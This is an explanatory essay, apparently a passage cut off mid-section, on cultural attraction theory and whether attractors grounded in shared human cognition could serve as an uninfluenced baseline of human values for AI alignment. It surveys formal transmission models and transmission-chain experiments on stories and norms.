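# Cultural attraction theory and whether shared human cognition can define natural values

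## What cultural attractors are and why they might define natural values

Cultural attraction theory is an account of how stories, skills, beliefs and customs stay recognisable as they pass through many people. According to the theory, people usually rebuild what they learn in their own minds rather than just copying it, and because their minds are much alike, they tend to rebuild it in similar ways. On this view, culture is stable largely because of these similar changes and only partly because of faithful copying. Dan Sperber, a French social and cognitive scientist, developed the idea from the 1980s on under the name "epidemiology of representations". Anthropologists, psychologists and linguists have since used it to study religion, folktales, grammar, medicine and portrait painting.

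Sperber calls the forms around which versions gather "attractors". If values have attractors too, we may be able to define natural human values as those people would return to through ordinary teaching and retelling if no powerful influence, such as widely used AI, pushed them elsewhere. It is far from certain that values have attractors, and this definition depends heavily on what exactly an attractor is.

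### Copying and rebuilding

The more familiar view is that culture spreads by copying. In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed the "meme", a unit of culture that replicates like a gene and spreads or dies out by selection. Copying seems to explain why Little Red Riding Hood is still the same tale after centuries of oral telling. If tellers had not kept to the story, their small changes would surely have accumulated until nothing of it was left.

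Sperber (2011), in *Cultural Attractors*, calls this inference obvious but rejects it. Printing and internet forwarding do replicate content, but otherwise people who pass something on preserve part of it and construct the rest to suit themselves. Sperber argues that tales survive such frequent changes because the changes lean towards the same few forms, rather than in all directions, and so tend to cancel one another out.

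Suppose, in Sperber's example, that someone has only ever heard a version of the tale that stops when the wolf eats the child. Although this version is shorter and easier to remember, Sperber guesses that she would either not retell it or give it a happy ending. If she doesn't retell it, the grim version becomes less common because fewer people pass it on. This is cultural selection, the change that results when people copy some variants, or some people, more often than others. If she changes the ending, that is transformation, in which a person alters an idea while learning, remembering or retelling it. Transformation can produce a happy ending among people who have never heard it, whereas selection can only favour one that somebody already tells.

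This is only a guess, and the printed record is mixed. Charles Perrault's 1697 version, which ends with the wolf eating Little Red Riding Hood, has lasted well, but it did so in print, a kind of transmission that Sperber sets aside.

*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives a firmer example, the word "red". The word covers a range of colours with no clear edge, but every speaker has a focal red, the shade that looks most typical. A child learning the word hears it applied to various objects. Her colour vision makes one region of the spectrum stand out, and she settles near it even if the samples lay some way off, rather than adopting the first sample or averaging them all. Other children have nearly the same colour vision and settle on nearly the same shade, so the word keeps its meaning, and words with much the same range turn up in many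 languages. "Crimson" and "indigo" lack this support, so people differ more about what they mean, unless something in their surroundings, such as indigo-dyed cloth, keeps the meaning stable.

A virus spreads by copying itself from host to host, but some conditions spread without a pathogen. Laughter, for example, is contagious because hearing it triggers something the listener could already do. Claidière and colleagues think that culture spreads in both ways, often within a single item. A child learning the word "dog" can imitate its sound but not its meaning, because nobody can observe a meaning. She has to work out, from a remark about one terrier, that the word covers all dogs and no cats.

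Attraction theory differs less from theories built on copying than the rhetoric on either side suggests. *What are cultural attractors?* (Buskell, 2017) reports a broad consensus that people both preserve and reconstruct culture, so much of the dispute is about proportions. But Buskell also finds that the two camps understand change differently. Copying theorists treat it as noise or error in a process that otherwise preserves, while attraction theorists see it as what learning normally consists of. This difference also affects the term "content bias", which means a tendency to notice, remember or pass on some kinds of content, such as threats or disgusting details, more than others. As copying theorists use the term, such a bias changes how many people hold a variant but not the variant itself. *Cultural evolution and cultural attraction* (Acerbi, 2025) restates the attractionist position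 in much the same terms as Sperber, saying that people continually reconstruct culture and that their psychological biases make the changes systematic.

### A pattern and its causes

In the 1996 book *Explaining Culture*, Sperber defines an attractor statistically. An idea or practice has many possible versions, and there is some probability that the next person will turn any one version into any other. When these probabilities favour changes towards a certain point, versions come to cluster at and around it, and the cluster marks an attractor. (Buskell distinguishes four senses in which theorists have used the word, and in formal models something can be an attractor in one sense but not in another.) Sperber adds, in a passage that Buskell quotes, that to say there is an attractor "is not to give a causal explanation" but to describe what needs one.

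*Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction* (Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz, 2018) compares an attractor to a centre of gravity or a life expectancy. A life expectancy of eighty is a useful fact about a population, but it does not cause anyone to live to eighty. Similarly, calling a belief an attractor does not explain why people keep coming back to it, and critics have called the theory circular on this ground. Scott-Phillips and colleagues reply that an explanation has to name a factor of attraction, a real cause in the mind or the environment that biases how ideas change in transmission, and that there must be evidence for this cause apart from the pattern itself.

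Their example is portraiture. Psychologists know from other work that a direct gaze holds attention better than an averted one. So where a rule about the sitter's gaze was relaxed, more sitters should look at the viewer over time. This happened in Renaissance Europe and in Korea under the Joseon dynasty, gradually and with many exceptions. The attractor is the type of portrait with a direct gaze, and the factor of attraction is human sensitivity to eyes.

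Factors of attraction are a mixed lot. Buskell sorts them into three kinds:

- **Reconstructive learning** covers what a learner brings to the task of making sense of what others say and do: background knowledge, inference, emotion, interests. Colour vision belongs here, and so do local beliefs that a learner has picked up earlier.
- **Motivation** covers whatever makes people want to use or transmit a variant. The example, which Buskell takes from the anthropologist Olivier Morin, is the Manchu haircut, a shaved head with a braid behind. It spread through China because the Qing dynasty made it compulsory on pain of death.
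- **Ecology** covers the surroundings. People who have no clay do not write on clay tablets.

The haircut shows that an attractor need not be natural, free or good. Men wore the style for fear of execution, but by this usage it can be an attractor just as the happy ending is, and the edict is a factor of attraction. Anyone who wants to define natural values with this theory must therefore decide which factors count and keep only the attractors that depend on those.

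The theory also doesn't determine which attractors are natural. Scott-Phillips and colleagues insist that it has always included ecological factors, such as writing, which lets people keep narratives that are hard to remember, and computers, which make complex calculation common. An AI system that a whole population consults would be another ecological factor. Values in that population would still have attractors, though they might be different ones, and an attraction theorist could describe them with the same tools without thinking that anything had gone wrong.

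### Why anyone would want a baseline

The reason to tell the two sets apart comes from research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act on what people want or value. The usual methods try to bring a system's behaviour close to human preferences. This works as a definition of success only if those preferences don't change while the system is being fitted to them.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, simulates a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each person's values are a point V in a space of possible values, and the assistant estimates that point with a running average, M, that gives more weight to the recent past. People explore a little at random, move towards their neighbours' values and learn from their circumstances. They also move towards M by α(M − V) at each step, where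 α is the strength of the assistant's influence. Since M always lags behind V, a large α holds people close to their past values while the world around them changes. Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in.

In the model, the problem is hard to detect by asking users, because how much people rely on the assistant depends only on how well M matches V. A person and an assistant can therefore drift out of touch with their circumstances together while reliance stays high. The simulation includes an external reference for judging this drift, a moving point that represents the values best suited to current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues say that this point is not an ethical standard, and nobody outside the simulation can observe it.

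Attempts to fix the definition of alignment have not solved this problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions that allow for preferences to change under the AI's own influence. Each either tends to permit influence that people would not want or is so risk-averse that it rules out too much. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats the task as measuring and governing that influence, which includes deciding which forms of it are acceptable. That decision requires a standard, and present preferences are a poor one if AI has already helped to form them. Preferences from an earlier year would avoid this problem, but the choice of year looks arbitrary, and holding people to those preferences would be another form of lock-in.

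Attractors seem to solve this problem. They would let values change, since an attractor is a tendency rather than a fixed list of opinions, and AI need not have produced them. They would also give meaning to the idea that people, left to themselves, would return to certain values. Singh (2025), in *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold*, argues that people without any culture, placed in an empty habitat, would eventually produce most or all of a set of complex traditions found around the world, including hero tales, dance songs, shamanism, beliefs in supernatural punishment and institutions of justice. This is close to describing human culture without outside influences. However, it describes traditions more than values, and Singh attributes the convergence mainly to people keeping whatever seems to serve their goals, such as healing the sick or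 getting others to cooperate, and less to how they reconstruct what they hear.

### The baseline proposal

Together, these ideas yield the proposal that values at attractors set by shared human cognition can serve as the uninfluenced standard for a community's values. This baseline proposal requires four premises.

1. People transform values in shared directions as the values spread.
2. The directions come from shared human cognition.
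3. Investigators can identify the resulting attractors apart from the influence of AI.
4. Values at these attractors have some moral authority.

The claim that people transform values in shared directions is empirical, and the examples so far provide little evidence about it because they concern a story, a colour word and a way of painting faces. A child learns a value such as fairness or obedience from conduct, praise and punishment as well as from talk, and the value's history may be more like that of the haircut than that of the fairy tale. Alternatively, fairness may be partly like "red" and partly like "crimson", with a core that everyone reconstructs in the same way and details that each society fills in for itself.

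The claim about cognition is also empirical. It could be false even if values converge, since the same laws, markets or dangers may change people in the same direction. The influence of cognition also depends on how an idea spreads. *When does psychology drive culture?* (Morin, 2011) argues that universal psychology shapes a tradition strongly when the chain of transmission is long and each person reaches only a few others. The Kwaio of Malaita, in the Solomon Islands, believed in watchful ancestral spirits for some two thousand years in tiny, scattered settlements, where an idea without intuitive appeal would probably have died out. Christian missionaries on the coast had schools and books and could teach hundreds of people at a time, so they could spread a doctrine as puzzling as the Trinity. Most islanders are now Christian. If Morin is right, shared cognition has the least influence where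 a few sources, such as widely used AI systems, address everybody.

Whether anyone can identify the attractors independently of AI depends partly on measurement. It also depends on choosing a reference environment, the social and technical conditions under which the measurement counts, and data alone may not settle that choice. No transmission experiment or survey could establish the claim of moral authority, because it concerns what people ought to give weight to. That claim could be false even if the other three premises were true.

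No author appears to defend the four premises together. The proposal takes its account of transformation from attraction theory and the need for a standard from alignment research. The step from "people tend to return to this" to "this deserves respect" comes from neither. Attraction theorists offer an explanation of culture, not an ethics. Scott-Phillips and colleagues give the theory's main objective as explaining why cultural items take the forms they do, whether or not those forms do anyone any good. One of their examples of an attractor is the belief that genetically modified food endangers health. They suggest that this belief persists because genetic modification conflicts with people's intuitions about how living things work, and they add that there is no scientific evidence for the danger.

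## What the mathematical models say about where attraction leads

Mathematical models can show what would follow if people changed values in shared directions, but not whether people do. The results depend on details that are easy to miss when theorists state the idea only in words.

### A norm with two versions

Suppose that a community has a norm about lying. The lenient version permits white lies and the strict version doesn't. Each person learns the norm from one other person and sometimes changes it in the process. Someone with a lenient teacher comes away strict with probability 0.1, and someone with a strict teacher comes away lenient with probability 0.3. (These numbers are invented.) If s is the strict share in one round of learning, the share in the next round is

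s′ = 0.7s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.6s.

The share stops changing when s′ equals s, which happens at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. It moves toward 25% from any starting point. An entirely strict community goes to 70%, 52% and 41% in the first three rounds, while an entirely lenient one goes to 10%, 16% and 20%. Learners keep switching even at 25%, but the share stays constant because 7.5% of them go from strict to lenient in each round and another 7.5% go the other way.

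If both changes are ten times rarer, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03, the resting point is still 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03), or 25%, but the community takes much longer to get there. In the first case, the distance to 25% shrinks by a factor of 0.6 each round, so it halves in less than two rounds. In the second, the factor is 0.96 and halving takes 17 rounds. If a round is a human generation of 25 years, that is more than four centuries. So the norms people hold today may be a poor guide to where transmission is leading, especially if people mostly learn faithfully.

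Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, derive the general formula for two languages, which applies equally to two norms. The long-run share of one version is the rate of switching into it divided by the sum of the two switching rates. The formula has exceptions, chiefly when neither version ever turns into the other, so the community keeps the shares it began with. Otherwise the long-run shares depend only on the ratio of the rates, and anything that changes this ratio, including AI, changes them.

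### Counting who influences whom

The chain above gives every teacher the same number of learners. Claidière and colleagues allow for differences with a table that they call an evolutionary causal matrix. Each row stands for a type of item at one moment and each column for a type at the next. The number in a cell is how many items of the column's type one item of the row's type adds, on average. Their main example is the word "data", which English speakers borrowed from Latin and pronounce either "dar-ta" or "day-ta":

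| | adds "dar-ta" | adds "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| each "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| each "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

Each pronunciation produces more of itself at the same rate, 5, but the rates at which they produce each other differ. People who hear "dar-ta" often end up saying "day-ta", because it fits the English sound system better, and the opposite change is rare. Claidière and colleagues start a simulation with one "day-ta" in a thousand. After 40 steps, the mix has stabilised at 14% "dar-ta" and 86% "day-ta".

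A little algebra gives the same figures. If there are a instances of "dar-ta" and b of "day-ta", the next step has 5a + 0.1b of the first and 4a + 5b of the second. The proportions hold steady when both numbers grow by the same factor, λ:

5a + 0.1b = λa

4a + 5b = λb

The larger solution is λ = 5 + √0.4, or about 5.63, with b/a = √40, or about 6.32, so a is 13.7% of the total and b is 86.3%. This mix (a, b) is the matrix's leading left eigenvector. Multiplying it by the matrix enlarges it without changing its proportions, and it grows faster than any other mix with that property. Every starting mix approaches it, here quite fast. The share of "day-ta" goes from 0.1% to 44% in one step, then to 61% and 70% in the next two. The norm about lying is a special case in which each row adds up to 1, λ is 1, and the eigenvector is 25% strict and 75% lenient.

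Selection is another special case. Claidière and colleagues represent it with a matrix in which each type produces almost nothing except itself, at a rate of 4 for one type and 5 for the other. The second type then takes over, as in a textbook model of natural selection. In another matrix, which represents conformity, each item adds one of its own type and removes a tenth of an item of the other. Neither type has a built-in advantage, and whichever is ahead drives the other out. Where such a community settles depends on its past, so there is no single place it would go if left alone.

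Claidière and colleagues also note that the same type can be an attractor in one population and not in another, because its success depends on which other types are present and how they affect each other. Swapping the 4 and the 0.1 in the table, as might be right for a community whose language favours the Latin vowel, gives "dar-ta" the 86%. This complicates the baseline proposal. English speakers lean towards "day-ta" because of a learned sound system, so the matrix has an attractor that shared human cognition doesn't explain. A matrix for values would likewise look the same whether its numbers came from human nature, religion or law.

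The numbers for "data" are illustrative, and Claidière and colleagues offer the matrices only as a rough sketch of an approach.

### Whether selection overrides attraction

Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, built the first formal model of attraction and found that selection alone decided the outcome. One of their examples is a norm of fairness in Illinois sharecropping. The great majority of contracts there either split the crop equally or give the landowner two shares for every one the farmer gets, depending on the community. Contracts hardly vary within a community, even though the quality of land varies widely. Henrich and Boyd suggest that simple ratios are easier to grasp and remember than a ratio like 1.38 to 3.13, so people who come across an odd contract tend to mistake it for one of the simple ones.

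In the model, each person's idea of the fair split is a number x, running from 0 for equal shares to 1 for two to one. These two endpoints are the attractors. A learner picks someone to learn from and infers an idea that is nearer to one of them than that person's x is. If x is below a threshold m, the inferred idea is a fraction β of the way from x to 0, and if x is above m, it is a fraction β of the way from x to 1. Learners prefer to learn from people with a higher x, perhaps because those who believe in the two-to-one contract do better on average. The chance of picking someone is proportional to 1 + sx, where s is the strength of selection. In Henrich and Boyd's simulation, β is 0.5, s is only 0.05 and m is 0.6, so attraction is much stronger than selection, and ideas on most of the scale are pulled towards equal shares.

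Within a few rounds nearly everyone is close to 0 or 1, and attraction then changes almost nothing, because people near 0 produce learners near 0 and people near 1 produce learners near 1. The only remaining difference is that learners pick the second group 5% more readily, so the ratio of two-to-one people to equal-shares people grows by 5% a round. If two-to-one people start at 40% of the population, they reach 99% after about a hundred rounds. Chance can reverse this result in a small population, but otherwise even very weak selection determines which group takes over.

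In this model, attraction still reduces an infinite range of possible contracts to two, so nobody ends up at, for example, 1.38 to 3.13. If values worked like this, shared cognition would limit humanity to a few norms, and which of them a community adopted would depend on whom its members admired. A baseline could then rule out some values as unnatural without identifying which of the rest was the natural one.

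Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, reject Henrich and Boyd's conclusion. They argue that attraction is probabilistic, and that in a model that reflects this, both selection and attraction affect where a population ends up. Their example is the number of cigarettes people smoke a day, from 0 to 30. As Buskell describes the model, a new generation replaces the old one at each step. Selection occurs when each newcomer chooses someone to learn from, with a preference for people who smoke ten a day. The newcomer then settles on her own number, and attraction pulls most strongly towards 5 and 25.

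If newcomers choose at random whom to copy, the population comes to follow the attraction curve, with most smokers near 5 or 25. When selection and attraction both have some effect, one cluster forms at 10 and others form close to, but not at, 5 and 25. When selection is strong, smokers gather around 10, although the attraction curve has no peak there.

Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, trace the disagreement to two assumptions in the earlier model. One is that selection favours a point that is also an attractor. Selection might instead favour a point between attractors, such as a contract a little above the threshold. If attraction remains as rigid as before, the population will still end up at two to one, the attractor on that side, because attraction determines the exact point once selection has determined the side.

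The other assumption is that nobody ever crosses from one side to the other, and this is what makes weak selection all-powerful. The norm about lying shows why. Let learners pick strict teachers 5% more readily than lenient ones and keep everything else as it was:

| lenient to strict | strict to lenient | strict share without selection | strict share with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% | 26% |
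| 0.01 | 0.03 | 25% | 54% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 25% | 94% |
| 0 | 0 | stays where it starts | 100% |

The bottom row is Henrich and Boyd's case. With no crossing, a 5% advantage accumulates each round until the strict norm takes over. In the top row, learners undo the advantage almost as fast as it builds up. An investigator who knew only the natural resting point of the first three communities could not tell them apart, yet a slight preference for strict teachers barely changes one of them and greatly changes another.

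The row closest to real life probably differs from value to value and has to be determined empirically. Acerbi and Mesoudi find Claidière and Sperber's conclusion more convincing but doubt that models alone can settle the dispute. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, offers a historical case in which prestige did not override attraction. Younger painters produced more portraits with a direct gaze than their elders had, despite the prestige of famous Renaissance painters.

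Henrich and Boyd's second model is a bigger problem for a baseline, because in it a norm can be stable without attraction. A learner watches ten people, misreads each of them one time in five, and adopts whatever she takes to be the majority view. Even with this error rate, only about 2% of learners in a community that starts out unanimous will get its norm wrong. This holds equally for intuitive and arbitrary norms. Two communities with the same minds and surroundings can therefore keep different norms indefinitely, so a value's persistence is weak evidence that people are drawn to it.

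### What learners lean towards

The switching rates in these models are assumed, but Griffiths and Kalish derive them from an account of learning. They study iterated learning, in which each person learns from someone who learned in the same way. Their learners are Bayesian. Each starts with a prior, which is what she leans towards before seeing any data, and combines it with the evidence by Bayes' rule to get her posterior.

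Suppose every learner starts by giving the strict norm about lying a probability of 25%. She then sees her teacher handle one awkward situation, and teachers act on their own norm 80% of the time. Bayes' rule raises her probability for the strict norm to 57% if the teacher refuses to tell a white lie, and lowers it to 8% if the teacher tells one.

The outcome depends heavily on how the learner chooses between the norms. Griffiths and Kalish first consider learners who sample from the posterior, so that someone who is 57% confident in the strict norm adopts it 57% of the time. They note that people often match probabilities in this way. Lenient teachers then produce strict learners with probability 0.176, and strict teachers produce lenient ones with probability 0.527. The strict share settles at 0.176/(0.176 + 0.527) by the formula for two versions, which is 25%, the same as the prior. If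 teachers act on their norm 95% of the time, the two rates fall to 0.060 and 0.179, and the community changes more slowly but still settles at 25%.

Griffiths and Kalish prove that this happens with any number of hypotheses and any amount of data, provided that all learners share the same prior and no hypothesis is impossible for later learners to abandon. Intuitively, the influence of what the first teacher did fades after a few learners, whereas the prior affects every learner. This is the most encouraging result in the field for the baseline proposal. If it held for values, a long enough chain of teaching would remove the effect of whatever people were taught at the start and reveal what human minds lean towards.

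This result doesn't hold for learners who always adopt the most probable hypothesis. If teachers act on their norm only 70% of the time, even a learner who sees strict conduct gives the strict norm a probability of just 44%. Every learner therefore chooses the lenient norm, and a 75% lean toward it becomes unanimity in a single round. But if teachers are 80% reliable, the evidence outweighs the prior, so learners adopt whichever norm they see and the community settles at half strict and half lenient, as though nobody leaned either way. The resting point therefore depends on how much each generation sees of the last as well as on what people are like.

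Even with the right kind of learner, the prior need not be natural. Griffiths and Kalish warn against reading it as a set of innate constraints on language, because it reflects everything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard to adopt, including memory limits and what the learner already knows from other parts of life. If people had grown up taking advice from AI systems, that experience would shape how they learned the norm about lying, and a chain of such people would converge on a prior that AI had helped to form.

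The requirement that everyone share the same prior is also hard to meet. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues simulated chains of twenty people learning whether a grammatical rule applies, each from ten sentences the previous person produced. Some learners leaned weakly towards the rule, as if they had already seen it followed in two of three sentences. Others leaned strongly against it, as if they had seen it followed in only one of eleven. A chain of only the first kind settled at 67% use of the rule, and a chain of only the second kind at 9%, as the theory predicts.

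An equal mix of the two kinds of learner has an average prior of 38%, but the mixed chain settled at 27%. Ten real sentences easily outweigh a bias equivalent to three imaginary ones but have much less effect on a bias equivalent to eleven, so the weakly biased learners changed more. They used the rule 36% of the time, far below the 67% they would have reached among themselves, while the strongly biased learners moved only from 9% to 17.5%. In a further simulation, 95% of the learners had no bias and 5% strongly favoured the rule. The minority raised the rule's use to almost 80%. When learners chose the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling, nearly everyone came to follow the rule.

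Navarro and colleagues also show that a population whose members share a single prior can fail to converge on it. They imagine jurors who vote in turn, each seeing the previous vote. Every juror leans 60% towards the plaintiff and mistakes her neighbour's vote for fresh evidence, although both heard the same trial. Support for the plaintiff drifts up to 67% along the chain because each juror in effect counts the trial twice. Moral opinions seem especially prone to this, since people often treat agreement as a further reason for their view even when those who agree had the same upbringing and read the same books.

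So if people differ in how firmly they hold their values, as they surely do, a chain of transmission could end up reflecting the values of a stubborn few. Humans would have produced that outcome without any AI, but it would not come from *shared* cognition, which the baseline proposal relies on.

### Four meanings of "attractor"

Theorists have used "attractor" for different kinds of result that these models produce. Buskell separates four senses: a pattern in how individuals transform what they learn, a point around which variants cluster, a variant that becomes more frequent, and an equilibrium at which the population settles. The four may coincide when transformation is the only force at work, which could be why attraction theorists took so long to notice the ambiguity. They no longer coincide once selection is added to the smoking model.

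The same thing happens with values. In the community in the second row of the table above, 1% of learners with lenient teachers become strict, 3% of those with strict teachers become lenient, and everyone slightly prefers strict teachers. In this example, 10% of the community is strict at the start.

- In the sense of a transformation pattern, the attractor is the lenient norm, because learners turn strict into lenient three times as readily as the reverse.
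- In the sense of a cluster point, it is the strict norm, which 54% of people end up holding.
- In the sense of increasing frequency, it is again the strict norm, which rises from 10%. Had the community started at 90%, it would be the lenient one.
- In the sense of an equilibrium point, it is a mixture of 54% strict and 46% lenient, which is not a norm that any one person could hold.

A baseline needs the first of these, the transformation pattern. The other three all depend on whom people choose to learn from, and one also depends on the starting point. If a standard were based on any of those three, an influence that made strict teachers more prominent would change it, even though the standard is supposed to be free of influence. But the transformation pattern is only a set of rates, so deriving a standard from it requires calculating where those rates would lead without selection. In this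 community, they would lead to 25% strict. That result is a hypothetical distribution of opinion, which could mean that the lenient norm is the natural one or that a community naturally contains both.

Switching selection off is also harder to justify than it sounds, because people's tendencies to follow the majority and imitate the successful are as much a part of human psychology as their memory for simple ratios. Singh's explanation of why shamanism and hero tales recur around the world relies mainly on people keeping what seems to serve their goals, which is closer to selection than to transformation. A baseline built on transformation alone would leave out much of this psychology.

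Including selection in the definition of attraction creates the opposite problem. Acerbi and Mesoudi object that Claidière and colleagues use "attraction" so broadly that it covers any directional change in culture, including conformity, prestige and faithful copying of a favoured variant. They see little use for a concept that means no more than "cultural evolution", and recommend limiting it to transformation. Their objection is a bigger problem for the baseline proposal than for the science. In the broad sense, attraction includes a population's values drifting wherever its AI systems push them, so a standard based on it cannot identify this or any other directional change as interference.

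Even the narrow sense has no sharp boundary, as Acerbi and Mesoudi go on to show. Suppose a mother values honesty, loyalty and piety, and her son takes up only the first two. He has copied two values faithfully and selected against the third if the unit of analysis is the single value, but he has transformed her outlook if the unit is the outlook as a whole. Anyone computing a baseline would have to choose a unit first, and the fading of piety would count towards the natural standard under one choice but not the other. Morin concedes the general point, since the rise of the direct gaze could equally well be described as painters copying the most successful portraits or as painters altering their elders' style.

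Morin disagrees, however, with Acerbi and Mesoudi's further claim that narrow attraction is the same as "guided variation", a process in older models of cultural evolution in which people improve a practice by their own trial and error and others then copy the result. He objects that this splits learning into one process that changes things and another that preserves them. Medieval scribes did both with a single skill, their knowledge of the language. They used it to correct words that looked wrong, which sometimes restored the original text and sometimes introduced a new error. Morin's reply doesn't address the complaint about the broad sense, but it does explain why attraction is so hard to see in a culture that appears stable.

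His analogy is a faulty photocopier that makes every copy a little darker than the original. If each copy is used as the next original, the page eventually turns black. After that, the machine seems to work perfectly because every black sheet yields another just like it, and someone who arrived then would discover the fault only by copying a different page. Similarly, a norm that parents hand on unchanged may be stable because people copy it carefully or because it has already reached the form that they would turn it into anyway. To tell these apart, an investigator has to start people off with a norm that doesn't suit them and watch what they do to it.

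## What people do to stories and norms in transmission experiments

In a typical transmission chain experiment, the first participant reads a short text and then writes it out from memory or retells it to someone else. The second participant gets only that version and produces another, and so on along the chain, as in the game of telephone. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett developed the method in the early twentieth century, and researchers have since used it on folktales, rumours, urban legends and, recently, norms.

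Participants in a standard chain can't choose whom to learn from or whether to pass the text on, so *Characterizing the Interaction of Cultural Evolution Mechanisms* (2025) treats such chains as evidence of what happens without selection. These chains therefore come closest to directly measuring the transformation pattern that a baseline needs. To study selection, experimenters use groups whose members can see several other people's choices and decide which to copy. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) reports that many participants in such groups follow the majority, and that they copy prestigious people when prestige is a reliable sign of success.

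Most chain experiments count how much of the original text survives, so they are better at detecting what people leave out than how people change the content.

### What people remember and what they share

Most of this research concerns content biases. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) used a typical design on a larger scale than most, recruiting 1,080 people in the UK for chains of three. Acerbi wrote three short stories, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In one story, a disease breaks out in a hospital. It spreads through contaminated faeces in the toilets in the disgusting version, and through people touching each other in the neutral version. The other two stories tested negative content and threats in the same way. Each version went down 60 chains, and coders checked which of about ten pieces of information remained at each step.

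People retold the negative and threatening stories more completely than their neutral counterparts, but the disgusting detail made no difference. Acerbi then asked another 1,200 people whether they would share the stories on social media, either anonymously or with friends. The negative story was the only one they were more willing to share than its neutral counterpart, and this held in both conditions. They were less willing to share the disgusting story than the neutral one when sharing anonymously.

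These results depend partly on the scoring method. Acerbi scored each story as a whole, assuming that an attractive detail helps people remember everything around it. When Acerbi scored only the detail that differed between versions, the negative version still did better, but now the disgusting detail had an advantage and the threatening one didn't. So only the finding about negative content holds under both methods, and it may be partly due to the material, since the two versions of the negative story differed more in tone than the other pairs did.

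Earlier evidence for a disgust bias was stronger. Eriksson and Coultas (2014), in *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats*, rewrote urban legends to be more or less disgusting and passed them along two kinds of chain. In one, participants recalled what they had read. In the other, they chose what to read and what to pass on. The disgusting versions lasted longer in both. But when Eriksson, Coultas and de Barra (2016), in *Cross-cultural differences in emotional selection on transmission of information*, compared Americans with Indians, they found the bias for rats and maggots only among the Americans. Indian participants were less interested in passing on such stories and more interested in passing on happy surprises and good news, such as the opening of a new public facility. Disgust is an obvious candidate for a shared human reaction, and people everywhere may well feel it, but whether it makes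 them repeat a story seems to vary between cultures.

Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, reviews the wider literature and finds that, broadly, the evidence that people favour threats and bad news is strongest for attention and memory. The evidence is much less consistent for the decision to tell someone else, because that decision depends on the audience. In one experiment, people favoured negative information when the receiver was absent but not when they were face to face, presumably because people dislike giving bad news in person. Social information, about relationships and other people's behaviour, is remembered well, but few studies have tested whether people prefer to share it.

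Remembering a story and choosing whether to forward it affect transmission differently. Memory can change the story. In one chain experiment that Stubbersfield describes, participants turned ambiguous events into negative ones. Choosing what to forward usually leaves the text unchanged, so it acts as selection. A society that passes things on by retelling them could therefore settle on different content, including different values, from one that mostly forwards them, even if people in both had the same minds.

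Chain experiments can also produce different results from memory tests on single individuals. People often remember information that contradicts a stereotype better than information that confirms it, because it surprises them. In a chain experiment from 2000, also covered in Stubbersfield's review, this advantage held only for the first few people, and the stereotypical information survived better over the whole chain.

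Two experiments come closer to values. *Social transmission favours the 'morally good' over the 'merely arousing'* (Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues, 2019) used stories with a moral and a non-moral version. In one story, Nigel finds that his bicycle has a flat tyre. In the moral version a vandal slashed it, and in the non-moral version a thorn punctured it. Ten chains of four people recalled the moral versions no better than the non-moral ones. However, a story was transmitted better when other people had rated the behaviour in it as more virtuous, but not when they had rated it as more wicked. A second study again found an advantage for good deeds. If people generally preferred negative content, we would expect the opposite.

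The other experiment, reported in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues, 2021), tested a single retelling rather than a chain. In it, 163 people in the UK and US listened to two invented creation myths and retold each one a few minutes later. They recalled 14% of the content overall but only 7% of the moral content, the lowest figure for any type. They recalled 34% of the content that violated biology, such as spiders changing into other animals. Moral content was no longer at a disadvantage once Berl and colleagues allowed for other differences between the passages, so morality seems to have neither helped nor hurt recall. They suggest that people had little reason to remember another society's rules, most of which were prohibitions.

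Berl and colleagues also had the myths read in a high-prestige or a low-prestige accent. The prestigious accent raised the odds of recalling a given point by only 16%, while relevance to survival raised them by 86%. This is mild evidence against prestige overriding attraction the way it did in Henrich and Boyd's model, although an accent is a weak form of prestige. But all the biases and background variables together explained only about a tenth of the variation in recall. Much of the rest came from differences between individual people and individual sentences.

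None of these experiments shows anyone adopting a value. A person can remember a story about a kind stranger without becoming kinder, or repeat one about a vandal because she disapproves of vandalism. To get evidence about values themselves, experimenters have to study what happens when people pass along rules about how to behave.

### From advice to prohibition

In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) investigated where injunctive norms come from. These are rules about what people ought or ought not to do, as opposed to facts about what people usually do. The researchers' explanation relies on two biases.

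The first is a preference for brevity in teaching. Someone who knows that some berries are poisonous can tell a child that they are poisonous, not to eat them, or both. Saying both is most helpful but takes longest. "Don't eat the berries" is short and still keeps the child safe, so some teachers will say only that. Their pupils don't hear the reason and so can't pass it on, whereas a pupil who learned only that the berries are poisonous can easily turn that into an instruction. Instructions without reasons should therefore accumulate, much as "day-ta" does in Claidière and colleagues' example.

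The second bias is a tendency to interpret a bare "don't" as a prohibition. "Don't approach rattlesnakes" is advice, and "Don't hit your brother" is a rule that comes with a punishment, but the grammar is the same. A learner who hears "Don't dax" without knowing what daxing is must guess whether it is advice or a rule. Partington and colleagues expected that people would tend to assume it was a rule.

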